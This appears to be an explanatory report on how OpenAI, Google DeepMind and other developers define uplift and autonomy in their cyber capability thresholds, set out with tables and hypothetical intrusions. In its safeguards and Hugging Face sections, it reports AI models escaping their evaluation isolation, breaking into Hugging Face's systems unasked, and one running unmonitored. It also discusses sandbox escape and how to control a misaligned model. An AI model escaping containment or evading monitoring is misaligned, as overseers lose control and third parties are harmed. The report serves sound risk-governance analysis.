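# Uplift and autonomy criteria in AI developers' cyber capability thresholds

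## What do uplift and autonomy mean in a cyber threshold?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer commits to testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and adding protections when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing frameworks that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by then, nine of which contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, in a field such as biological weapons or cyberattack, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and define such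 thresholds in it.

Companies respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. Usually the developer guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) more closely and limits what users can get out of the model. METR also counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI has since given the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it only to a small group of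 vetted customers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the fullest account of how developers set cyber thresholds. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that, as of January 2026, its members' thresholds were mostly variations on two. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The wordings change, though, and OpenAI was already revising its framework by August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

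### One intrusion, done two ways

To steal a company's customer database, a thief has to learn which of its machines can be reached from the internet, find a flaw in one of them, write code that exploits it, gain administrator rights, move on to other machines, locate the database and copy it out unnoticed. Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain.

In one version of the theft, the thief works through these steps using a model to interpret scan results and to write and fix scripts. The thief still decides which leads to follow and runs the commands. In the other version, the thief gives the model hacking tools and one instruction, "get me this company's customer database", and leaves it to carry out the steps alone.

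A developer worried about people using a model to help them carry out attacks will write an uplift criterion, which sets the threshold by how much the model improves what human attackers can achieve over a baseline. The baseline is what the same attackers could do without the model, or without any generative AI. A developer worried about the model carrying out attacks by itself will write an autonomy criterion, which sets the threshold by what the model can do without human direction during the task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk assessment from Shanghai AI Laboratory, draws the same distinction between a scenario where the model is a collaborator and one where it is the primary operator.

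Uplift is the difference a model makes to attackers' results. If attackers succeed in a fraction *p*₁ of their attempts with the model and *p*₀ without it, their uplift in success rate is *p*₁ − *p*₀, so calculating it requires both numbers. Measuring autonomy doesn't require a comparison group, because autonomy is a level rather than a difference.

A model that can complete an intrusion autonomously also provides uplift to almost anyone who can type the goal, and the uplift is large for someone who could never have broken in unaided. But a model that gets stuck halfway through every intrusion it attempts alone may still provide a lot of uplift to a person who can get it past that point.

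Real attacks tend to fall between the two versions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a University of California, Berkeley study by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), contrasts two cases from 2025 investigated by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, left 80–90% of the tactical work of an espionage campaign to AI. Jackson and colleagues treat the first as human direction and the second as autonomy. Yet by their own account, the criminal watched while the agent scanned thousands of network entry points and broke into companies. Anthropic has noted that the spies used about as many techniques as a medium-risk attacker would. They stood out because they had an AI agent orchestrate those techniques.

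### What an uplift criterion leaves open

A developer who writes "uplift" into a threshold still has to settle whose abilities the model raises, above what, and in which respect.

Microsoft's thresholds mention low-skilled attackers, while Amazon's concern a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. One of the conditions set by Magic, a developer of coding models, concerns a malicious expert. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most of its members concentrate on novices and say little about well-resourced state groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. A model can be useful to one kind of attacker and nearly useless to another. Novices gain from explanations that experts don't need, while experts may gain from a subtle lead in a large body of code that novices couldn't follow up. The Forum also leaves open whether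 to count the gain to a single attacker or the total across a population. Small gains for many thousands of novices might overwhelm defenders even if no single novice achieves anything spectacular.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Amazon measures uplift against publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. Jackson and colleagues object that most frameworks compare a new model with AI systems already in circulation, which makes growing danger look like acceptable progress. In a hypothetical case, novices succeed in 5% of attempts without AI, and in 20%, 35% and 50% with three successive models. Each of the later two models adds 15 percentage points over its predecessor, which the developer may call modest, but the third adds 45 points over no AI at all. Comparing with existing AI has some merit, because withholding a model does not take away what attackers can already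 get elsewhere. But a developer that uses only this comparison will not notice when the total uplift becomes intolerable.

The gain itself may be in skill, success rate, speed or volume. An expert who works twice as fast can attack twice as many companies without learning anything new, while a novice who completes a first intrusion after a month of trying has gained skill but very little speed. A few developers have put numbers on the gain. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework included a more than twofold time saving on key tasks, but OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Magic chose a tenfold fall in an expert's cost of breaking critical infrastructure or discovering new zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Most frameworks instead use an adjective such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier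 Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what it means.

### What an autonomy criterion leaves open

The sleeping thief gave the model one sentence of instruction. A tester might give it much more, such as the address of the vulnerable machine, the type of flaw, or a list of intermediate goals. Each hint leaves the model less to work out, so two models that both attacked "autonomously" may have done very different amounts of the work.

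Human corrections matter just as much. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and could not recover from simple errors without a person. OpenAI's assessment of Astra seven months later shows how quickly that description became outdated, but the failures are still instructive because a person can correct them with little effort. An attacker who checks in twice during the night to point out that the model already has the right password may turn a failed run into a successful one. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' thresholds as covering "fully, or mostly" automated attacks, which doesn't settle whether such a run counts as autonomous. OpenAI describes Astra as working without a person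 guiding each step, and a model that needs two corrections a night would fit that description.

Finally, thresholds differ in the kind of target they specify. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, counts automated attacks on unsecured systems as well as secured ones. Meta's first cyber scenario involves a fully patched corporate network that requires more than a password to log in. Several other developers refer to "hardened" targets, meaning systems with serious, maintained defences, but the Frontier Model Forum found little agreement on what counts as good security practice. Whether a model that can break into only poorly defended networks crosses the threshold therefore depends on how the target is defined.

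### Four ways to combine the criteria

A developer can base a cyber threshold on uplift, autonomy or both. The frameworks in force at the start of 2026 include examples of each, though classifying them takes some interpretation.

| Combination | What crosses the threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift only | The model adds enough to what attackers can achieve | Google DeepMind's cyber uplift level; Microsoft's High level |
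| Autonomy only | The model can carry out the attack itself | OpenAI's Critical level; G42's threshold |
| Either suffices | The model adds enough to attackers' abilities, or can carry out the attack itself | Anthropic's listed capability to "enhance or automate" destructive attacks |
| Both required | The model helps a specified kind of attacker and also automates the work | Amazon's threshold |

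Meta's criteria are difficult to classify because they seem to combine autonomy and uplift. Its main scenarios describe automated attacks, but it sets risk levels by how far a model "uniquely" enables a scenario. The attack must also be either much cheaper than the same service on the black market or quick to carry out. The word "uniquely" and the price comparison both imply a baseline, as uplift does.

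The evidence a developer needs depends on whether the threshold joins uplift and autonomy with "or" or "and". If either is enough to cross the threshold, the developer must rule out both to show that a model has not crossed it, and a string of failed solo attacks is evidence only about autonomy. If the threshold requires both, ruling out one is enough. Showing that a model has crossed an "or" threshold takes one convincing demonstration of either uplift or autonomy, while an "and" threshold requires evidence of both.

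### Which tests count as evidence

In most published cyber tests, the model works alone. In a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, the model attacks a deliberately flawed system in an isolated environment and succeeds if it retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model can safely attempt a multi-step intrusion. Both tests are directly relevant to autonomy, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that a CTF gives the model an explicit objective, that its solution may have been in the model's training data, and that a range may have no defenders.

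Measuring uplift requires human participants. In a controlled trial, researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare their performance. RAND, an American research institute, has studied human uplift and the performance of agents separately. In the human uplift study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), participants struggled even with AI assistance, and the uplift was not statistically significant. RAND then compared AI agents with humans. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Both the models and the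 method changed between the two studies, so it is unclear from them which change accounts for the different result.

Expert-steered testing falls between these. A skilled person directs the model, corrects it and does some of the steps. Results in every format depend on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to draw out a model's full capability through tools, prompts, computing budget and repeated attempts. If elicitation was poor, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no common standard for elicitation, which makes their results hard to compare.

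Evaluators sometimes use a test suited to one criterion to measure the other. Liu and colleagues assessed uplift with CTF challenges that agents attempted alone, because each challenge corresponds to a skill an attacker needs. An agent's success on these challenges is reasonable evidence of uplift, since it can probably do for a person what it can do alone. Failure is much weaker evidence against uplift. Liu and colleagues observed that their agents typically solved a challenge on the first try or not at all because they could not debug or change course after an error, which a human partner could do for them.

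The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers use several evaluations and sources of evidence together to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is sufficient. Its list of warning signs combines uplift and autonomy in one item, "assist with or autonomously discovering" a zero-day exploit, which is working code that uses a previously unknown flaw.

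### Whom or what the safeguards restrain

Safeguards against uplift target malicious users. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, screens inputs and outputs, monitors accounts for suspicious patterns, and reserves the strongest capabilities for vetted customers. These measures also work against a user who has the model carry out an entire attack on its own, because that user still has to ask for it.

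Safeguards against misuse do little when a model acts without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to see their full abilities, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, so a filter for malicious requests would have had no such request to catch. Safeguards against this kind of event have to act on the model's own conduct, through stronger isolation, monitoring of what its agents do, and training that keeps them within their instructions. OpenAI accordingly treats abuse by users separately from the alignment and monitoring of the model in its account of Astra.

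Regulators make a similar distinction. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes in cyber risk both lower barriers to entry for malicious actors and greater impact through automation. California's legislators defined catastrophic risk to include a sufficiently damaging cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, whether or not anyone intended it.

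## How does OpenAI word its High and Critical cyber thresholds?

The wording in force in December 2026 comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a 2023 document. OpenAI uses it to set High and Critical thresholds in three tracked fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). The thresholds concern severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, a High model could amplify existing pathways to such harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones.

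### High: removing bottlenecks

A model reaches the High cyber threshold when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says the model may do this by automating either an entire attack on a "reasonably hardened" target or the work of finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws. It defines neither phrase. Presumably a flaw can be operationally relevant without being a zero-day, since attackers succeed with old flaws that companies haven't patched.

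High is therefore about an effect on attackers, and automation is a means to that effect. OpenAI introduces automation with the words "including by", which normally introduce examples rather than a complete list, so a model could in principle remove a bottleneck without automating anything. Skilled labour is the obvious bottleneck. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of OpenAI's framework, described carrying out a cyberattack as a scarce skill that people mostly learn from experience. A model that taught this skill to thousands of novices would remove the bottleneck even if they carried out every step themselves. On this reading, High contains an uplift criterion, though OpenAI doesn't use the word.

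The High threshold could also be read more narrowly, as covering only automation. Both of OpenAI's examples involve automation, and so does its account of the risk, in which AI tips the balance against defenders by "significantly automating and scaling" existing attacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, read the threshold this way, called it vague, and objected that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automated their work.

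OpenAI's later statements favour the broader reading. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) explained the High threshold as OpenAI's models approached it. A model counts as High if it can use unknown flaws to write exploits that break into strongly protected systems from a distance, or if it can "meaningfully assist with" elaborate, hard-to-detect intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The second criterion doesn't mention automation.

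OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Tier 2 of the framework's cyber scale repeats most of the High definition but adds an opening phrase, "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Unlike the High definition, this wording identifies an attacker and mentions uplift. Tier 1 includes material technical help with active operations that use known methods, so ordinary help with a familiar kind of attack stays below Tier 2, the equivalent of High.

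This is good evidence of how OpenAI understands High, but it does not amend the threshold. When it published the legal document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The legal document also sets a much lower bar for harm than the Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, which may be why it mentions small organisations.

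Even on the broad reading, it is hard to tell how much help is enough. Suppose that five specialists can run ten intrusions a month, and that a model which interprets scans and drafts scripts raises this to fifty. A specialist still makes the decisions in each intrusion, so skilled labour still limits output. OpenAI gives no figure for deciding whether the model has removed the bottleneck or only widened it. It also does not say at what date a bottleneck must be present to count as "existing". If it must be present when the model arrives, a model cannot remove a bottleneck that an earlier one has already cleared.

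### Critical: acting without a person

A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it meets either of two conditions, which this report calls the zero-day condition and the novel-attack condition.

To meet the zero-day condition, a model equipped with tools must find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, "without human intervention", in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A single exploit would not be enough, nor would any number of exploits against programs written for competitions. The exploits must also be of "all severity levels", which probably means that they range up to the most severe. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended.

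To meet the novel-attack condition, a model must devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and execute it from end to end, "given only a high level desired goal", such as the thief's instruction to get a company's customer database. A model that carried out the theft with a leaked password and some well-known exploits would not meet the condition, however little help it received, because its strategy would not be novel. OpenAI emphasizes novelty because new kinds of operation are unpredictable and scarce. It gives the example of new methods of command-and-control, which attackers use to direct the machines they have compromised.

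A competent but conventional attack therefore belongs at High even if the model carries out all of it. GTG-1002's espionage campaign would fail both parts of the novel-attack condition, because people still did some of the tactical work and the group's techniques were unremarkable.

OpenAI has kept this wording but has also described it more loosely. It restated both conditions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it first suspected that Astra might be Critical, and again in a post on 1 September, when it confirmed the rating. In the 1 September post, OpenAI also explained Critical as meaning that the model works "without a person guiding each step", and it repeated the phrase two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model's release. The looser phrase looks like a summary for general readers, since the 1 September post also includes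 the formal conditions. If the phrase were the actual test, a model that needed occasional correction could be Critical.

### The biological thresholds in the same table

Unlike its cyber thresholds, OpenAI's biological thresholds specify whom the model helps, and the High one also specifies what to compare that help with.

| | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Person helped, at High | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Not specified |
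| Baseline, at High | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | Not specified, apart from the word "existing" |
| Uplift condition, at Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat | None |
| Autonomy condition, at Critical | With tools and equipment, the model completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention | The zero-day condition or the novel-attack condition |

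Someone designing a trial for cyber High has to choose both the participants and the baseline, and those choices can change the result. For biological High, the designer knows roughly who to recruit and what to give the control group, and the fixed 2021 baseline avoids comparing each model with its predecessor.

Among OpenAI's own categories, only cybersecurity has a High threshold that doesn't specify whom the model helps and what the comparison is. For AI self-improvement, for example, a High model must have as much impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline.

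OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline to choose which fields to track, but leaves it out of its definition of cyber High. It tracks a field only if the outcome it fears is "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. It counts an outcome as new if the scale, the type of attacker or the cost would have been out of reach. A tester could reasonably use the same baseline in a cyber trial.

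### A model that experts must steer

The missing uplift condition matters most for a model that is extremely useful to experts but cannot finish anything alone. Suppose ten experienced researchers can produce four zero-day exploits a year for hardened systems. With a new model, they produce 200 a year, for browsers, operating systems and power station controllers. The model completes no exploits unless a researcher chooses where it looks, redirects it when it gets stuck and repairs its final code.

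This model does not meet the zero-day condition, because a person intervenes in every exploit. It doesn't meet the novel-attack condition either, because the researchers give it far more than a goal. Read literally, OpenAI's definition puts the model below Critical, even if the researchers produced 2,000 exploits with it. The model would very probably be High, so OpenAI would have to protect it before release. But the stricter requirements at Critical would not apply, including OpenAI's commitment to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

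In biology, by contrast, a model that needed an expert's constant direction would still be Critical under the uplift condition if it enabled that expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

OpenAI has not explained the difference, but one could defend it using the company's general definitions. Critical covers threats with no ready precedent, and governments and criminals were finding and buying zero-days long before language models existed. More zero-days would therefore amplify an existing pathway, which falls under High. Few people can steer such a model, which also limits its output, whereas a developer or a thief can run as many copies of an autonomous model as they can afford.

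This defence has two weaknesses. OpenAI counts a change in scale or cost when it decides whether an outcome is new, and a fiftyfold increase in zero-days is a change in scale. The researchers could also cause the catastrophe that OpenAI associates with cyber Critical, in which "unilateral actors" hack military or industrial systems. An attack on a power station would do much the same damage whether or not a person had told the model where to look.

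OpenAI's general language about assistance supports a broad reading of the High cyber threshold, where the words "including by" leave room for assistance, but it cannot add assistance to the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI describes capability thresholds as covering what a system "might be able to help someone do" as well as what it might do on its own. It also defines the cybersecurity category by a model's ability "to assist" with tools and operations. But the general statement about thresholds applies to a table of three fields, and it is true of that table because the biological thresholds include help. OpenAI wrote help into the biological Critical threshold and left it out of the cyber one.

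OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the panel of company leaders that recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold, may consider all the available evidence. This gives the group latitude in judging a model's capabilities, but not in defining Critical. OpenAI could choose to treat the expert-steered model as Critical out of caution, but if it didn't, an outsider who disagreed would have difficulty identifying a commitment it had broken.

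A model cannot reach Critical only by assisting attackers, however much it helps them, but the safeguards required at Critical cover such assistance too. For Astra, OpenAI required safeguards that prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems, whether or not those users do some of the work.

### Long-range Autonomy and the misaligned model

OpenAI has a separate category, Long-range Autonomy, for sustained independent action. A model has this capability if it can carry out a sequence of actions long enough to cause the kind of harm that High describes, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". The sequence includes social engineering (deceiving people into giving away information or access) where necessary.

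A model could reach cyber High without having Long-range Autonomy. It might automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws but fail to carry out an operation that lasts a week and depends on persuading an employee to reset a password. Long-range Autonomy is a research category, so OpenAI studies it but sets no High or Critical level for it. In 2023, OpenAI tracked a broader category called Model Autonomy. Version 2 divided it into self-improvement, which OpenAI still tracks, and two research categories, Long-range Autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate. OpenAI doesn't track these two because it judged that its accounts of how they could lead to severe harm were not yet mature enough.

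OpenAI still responds to Long-range Autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked field. Here, a misaligned model is one that causes the harm itself, without a malicious user.

Cyber High is the only High threshold in the table that directly calls for safeguards against a misaligned model. These safeguards apply when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. Hacking skill could give a model a means of escape that advice about pathogens would not. OpenAI confines its models to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and monitors their actions. A model that can break into well-defended systems may also be able to break out of a sandbox, and if it can sustain a long plan, it could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

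OpenAI lists several arguments it might use to show that a misaligned model is under control. The simplest is that the model can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously. OpenAI can hardly use this argument for a model that reached High by automating whole attacks, although it might for one that reached High only by assisting people. Otherwise OpenAI has to show that the model's values or its obedience to instructions prevent harm, that oversight would catch harmful actions, or that the system gives the model no way to take them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use, but thought the proposed safeguards inadequate and complained that OpenAI did not state how much assurance they had to provide.

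The requirement covers large-scale internal deployment, so it did not apply to the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which were undergoing evaluation. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models do.

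### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The 2023 framework had four levels, and the cyber wording did once include an explicit measure of uplift.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any help with attacks is useful only for tasks other than programming, and the model cannot meaningfully execute parts of an operation | No such level |
| Medium | The model raises attackers' productivity on key tasks, for example by a more than twofold saving of time | No such level |
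| High | Without human intervention, the model develops high-value exploits against hardened targets, or executes an attack from a detailed strategy | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automation |
| Critical | Without human intervention, the model develops zero-day exploits across all software projects, or it carries out novel attacks from only a high-level goal | The zero-day condition covers many hardened critical systems, and the novel-attack condition is unchanged |

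The productivity test at Medium covered tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack, moving through a network and avoiding detection. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to replace professionals or speed up their work would improve the quality or quantity of attacks. It proposed to measure this uplift but set no threshold for acting on the result. Because OpenAI allowed itself to release models rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, a model could double the speed of professional attackers without triggering any restriction on its release.

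OpenAI explained in its list of changes for version 2 that it had removed the Low and Medium levels because they played no operational part in its preparedness work. This partly explains why the twofold figure, which was part of Medium, disappeared, a question Jackson and colleagues could not resolve. It remains unclear why OpenAI did not move the productivity test up to High, where it would have had consequences. For biology, the 2023 framework had uplift conditions at Medium, High and Critical, so the two fields have differed since the framework began.

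Version 2 also loosened the High threshold. In 2023, a High model had to work without human intervention. One difference from Critical was that a person could give a High model a detailed strategy, while a Critical model needed only a goal. In 2025, OpenAI dropped both the ban on intervention and the detailed strategy from High. Although the 2023 version defined High by autonomy, OpenAI already justified it partly by uplift, explaining that a High model's exploits would be usable by "actors of many skill levels".

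OpenAI made the zero-day condition for Critical easier to meet. The condition used to require a model to develop exploits across all software projects, which no model could plausibly do. It now requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, though OpenAI's description of the risk still refers to exploits for "all software".

### The revision announced in August 2026

OpenAI stated in Version 2 of the framework that it expected to revise the framework before it had a Critical model. Version 2 also required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 18 August 2026, while Astra's status was still uncertain, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite already under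 way. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the old text and set out in a blog post the safeguards that Astra needed.

There was still no sign of a published version 3 on 5 December 2026. OpenAI was using the two levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High, according to NDTV. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian report based on The Verge's coverage, explained the new rating in terms that closely match the 2025 zero-day condition: unknown flaws of any severity, in many well-protected critical systems, with no human involvement.

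OpenAI's disclosures about the revision concern safeguards more than thresholds. In August it promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment, and to better reflect the capabilities of future models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes some of the new practice. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These changes could make a dangerous model safer to develop, but they would not make the expert-steered model count as Critical.

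A more recent proposal would measure capability differently. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures neither uplift nor autonomy, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that it does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI is proposing the plan to the industry and has left open how anyone would enforce it.

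## How does Google DeepMind word its cyber threshold?

Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, while OpenAI has two, and it defines its threshold by the harm a model could add. The current wording comes from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which took effect on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Each is the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. A model reaches the cyber CCL, "Cyber uplift level 1", when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

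Google appears not to have replaced version 3.1 by early December 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still assesses weapons risks against both critical levels and the "tracked" levels that Google introduced in 3.1.

### Baseline and attackers

In a footnote that covers all its misuse levels, Google DeepMind explains that "additional" means relative to a baseline without generative AI. This avoids the problem Jackson and colleagues found, that most frameworks compare each new model only with the previous one.

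Google uses the strict baseline to classify a model, but it also compares the model with other AI when deciding what to do once the model has reached the level. It may accept the remaining risk of release partly because other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, so releasing one more adds little risk. It may relax its recommended security for the model's weights for similar reasons.

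The baseline is also hard to observe. Testers can bar a control group from using AI, but Google would still have to estimate how much damage attackers would do if neither they nor the defenders had AI. The last real data from before either side used AI are several years old.

Google's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors". The cyber level has no such limit, so it covers uplift to any attacker, including teenagers, criminal gangs and intelligence services. Expected harm is also a total across all attackers, so small uplift to thousands of novices counts alongside large uplift to one state.

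Google's cyber CCL has no condition about human intervention, so a model that experts must steer can reach it without reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold. For example, the model that helped ten researchers produce zero-day exploits would reach the CCL if attackers could use those exploits to do enough damage.

The drawback is that designers of uplift trials have no guidance about whom to recruit. A trial in which novices gain nothing from the model does not show whether experts would. Google mentions well-resourced states only as actors that might steal the model. Even so, it recommends a level of security aimed at insiders and non-state groups. It argues that automated defences and social adaptation could soften the effects of a theft, and that stricter security would reduce innovation too much.

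### How expected harm adds up

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If attackers make *N* attempts a year, succeed with probability *p* and do average damage *D* when they succeed, the expected annual harm is *N* × *p* × *D*, and a model can raise any of these three factors.

Suppose that without generative AI, attackers would make 1,000 attempts a year on hospitals, large companies and government agencies, and that one attempt in ten would succeed and do $50 million of damage. Google doesn't put a figure on "severe", so suppose also that it means an extra $10 billion of damage a year.

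| Scenario | Attempts a year | Success rate | Average damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 1,000 | 10% | $50 million | $5 billion |
| A few much worse attacks | 1,000 | 10% | $150 million | $15 billion |
| Many more ordinary attacks | 3,000 | 10% | $50 million | $15 billion |
| AI agents attacking alongside people | 1,000 by people, 4,000 by agents | 10% for people, 5% for agents | $50 million | $15 billion |

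In the scenario with a few much worse attacks, the model helps attackers do $5.05 billion of damage in each of two of the year's hundred successful attacks. In the scenario where ordinary attacks triple, attackers do more of the same work without learning to do anything new. In the last scenario, people attack exactly as before but also leave agents running unattended. The agents succeed half as often as the people do but still add $10 billion of damage, because starting another copy of an agent is much easier than training another hacker. Evidence of autonomy could therefore be enough to show that a model has reached an *uplift* level, provided that the autonomy multiplies attacks.

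John Hultquist of Google Threat Intelligence Group described something close to the third scenario in November 2026. He said attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unfixed flaws, but "with much greater speed and scale", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

Whether such a large number of attacks would meet the threshold depends on two phrases that Google DeepMind doesn't define, "high impact" and "at severe scale". Attacks that cost a hospital $50 million are presumably high impact, but attacks in which the same agents empty the bank accounts of dental practices might not be, whatever the total loss. "At severe scale" could describe the total harm, as in the table, or the harm from a single attack. If each attack has to be severe by itself, only the two $5.05 billion attacks count.

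Other parts of the framework give some support to each interpretation. Google's tracked level for CBRN weapons concerns attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm", which judges severity by the individual attack. But Google also uses "additional expected harm at severe scale" in its level for harmful manipulation, where a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour over many interactions and the harm presumably accumulates. The total is the more natural interpretation because an expected value already adds up events of different sizes, though Google does not say this explicitly.

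### From two cyber levels to one

Google DeepMind used to have a separate threshold for cyber autonomy. Versions 1.0 (May 2024) and 2.0 (February 2025) of its *Frontier Safety Framework* include it, but version 3.0 (September 2025) does not.

| Version | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Cyber enablement or uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | The model can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security | The model enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure |
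| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | The model can drastically reduce the cost of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security, for example through full automation | The model significantly assists with high-impact attacks and reduces their overall cost or resources at least tenfold |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | No such level | The model provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
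| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | No such level | Unchanged |

In 2024, the two levels covered different targets and different kinds of help. Google DeepMind reasoned that people with little expertise could already break into poorly defended organisations, but that automation would make such attacks much cheaper and allow them at scale. It also reasoned that attacks on important targets took expertise at every stage, and that a model might get amateurs past the difficult steps. A model that either automated the first kind of attack or helped amateurs with the second reached a CCL, so together the levels worked as an "or" threshold. The expert-steered model would have reached neither level, because it doesn't automate attacks or help amateurs.

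Version 2.0 closed most of that gap. Google DeepMind renamed the enablement level "uplift", removed the reference to an amateur, and explained that a model at this level could help "fairly well-resourced threat actors" attack critical businesses, governments and infrastructure at lower cost. The expert-steered model reduces the researchers' labour per exploit fiftyfold, so it might have met the tenfold condition, depending on how much of an attack's total cost goes into exploits.

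The autonomy level changed more subtly. Version 1.0 required full automation, but version 2.0, from February 2025, gave it as an example of how a model might reduce costs. A tool that cut the cost of a break-in by 95% could therefore reach "Cyber autonomy level 1" even if it left a person in charge.

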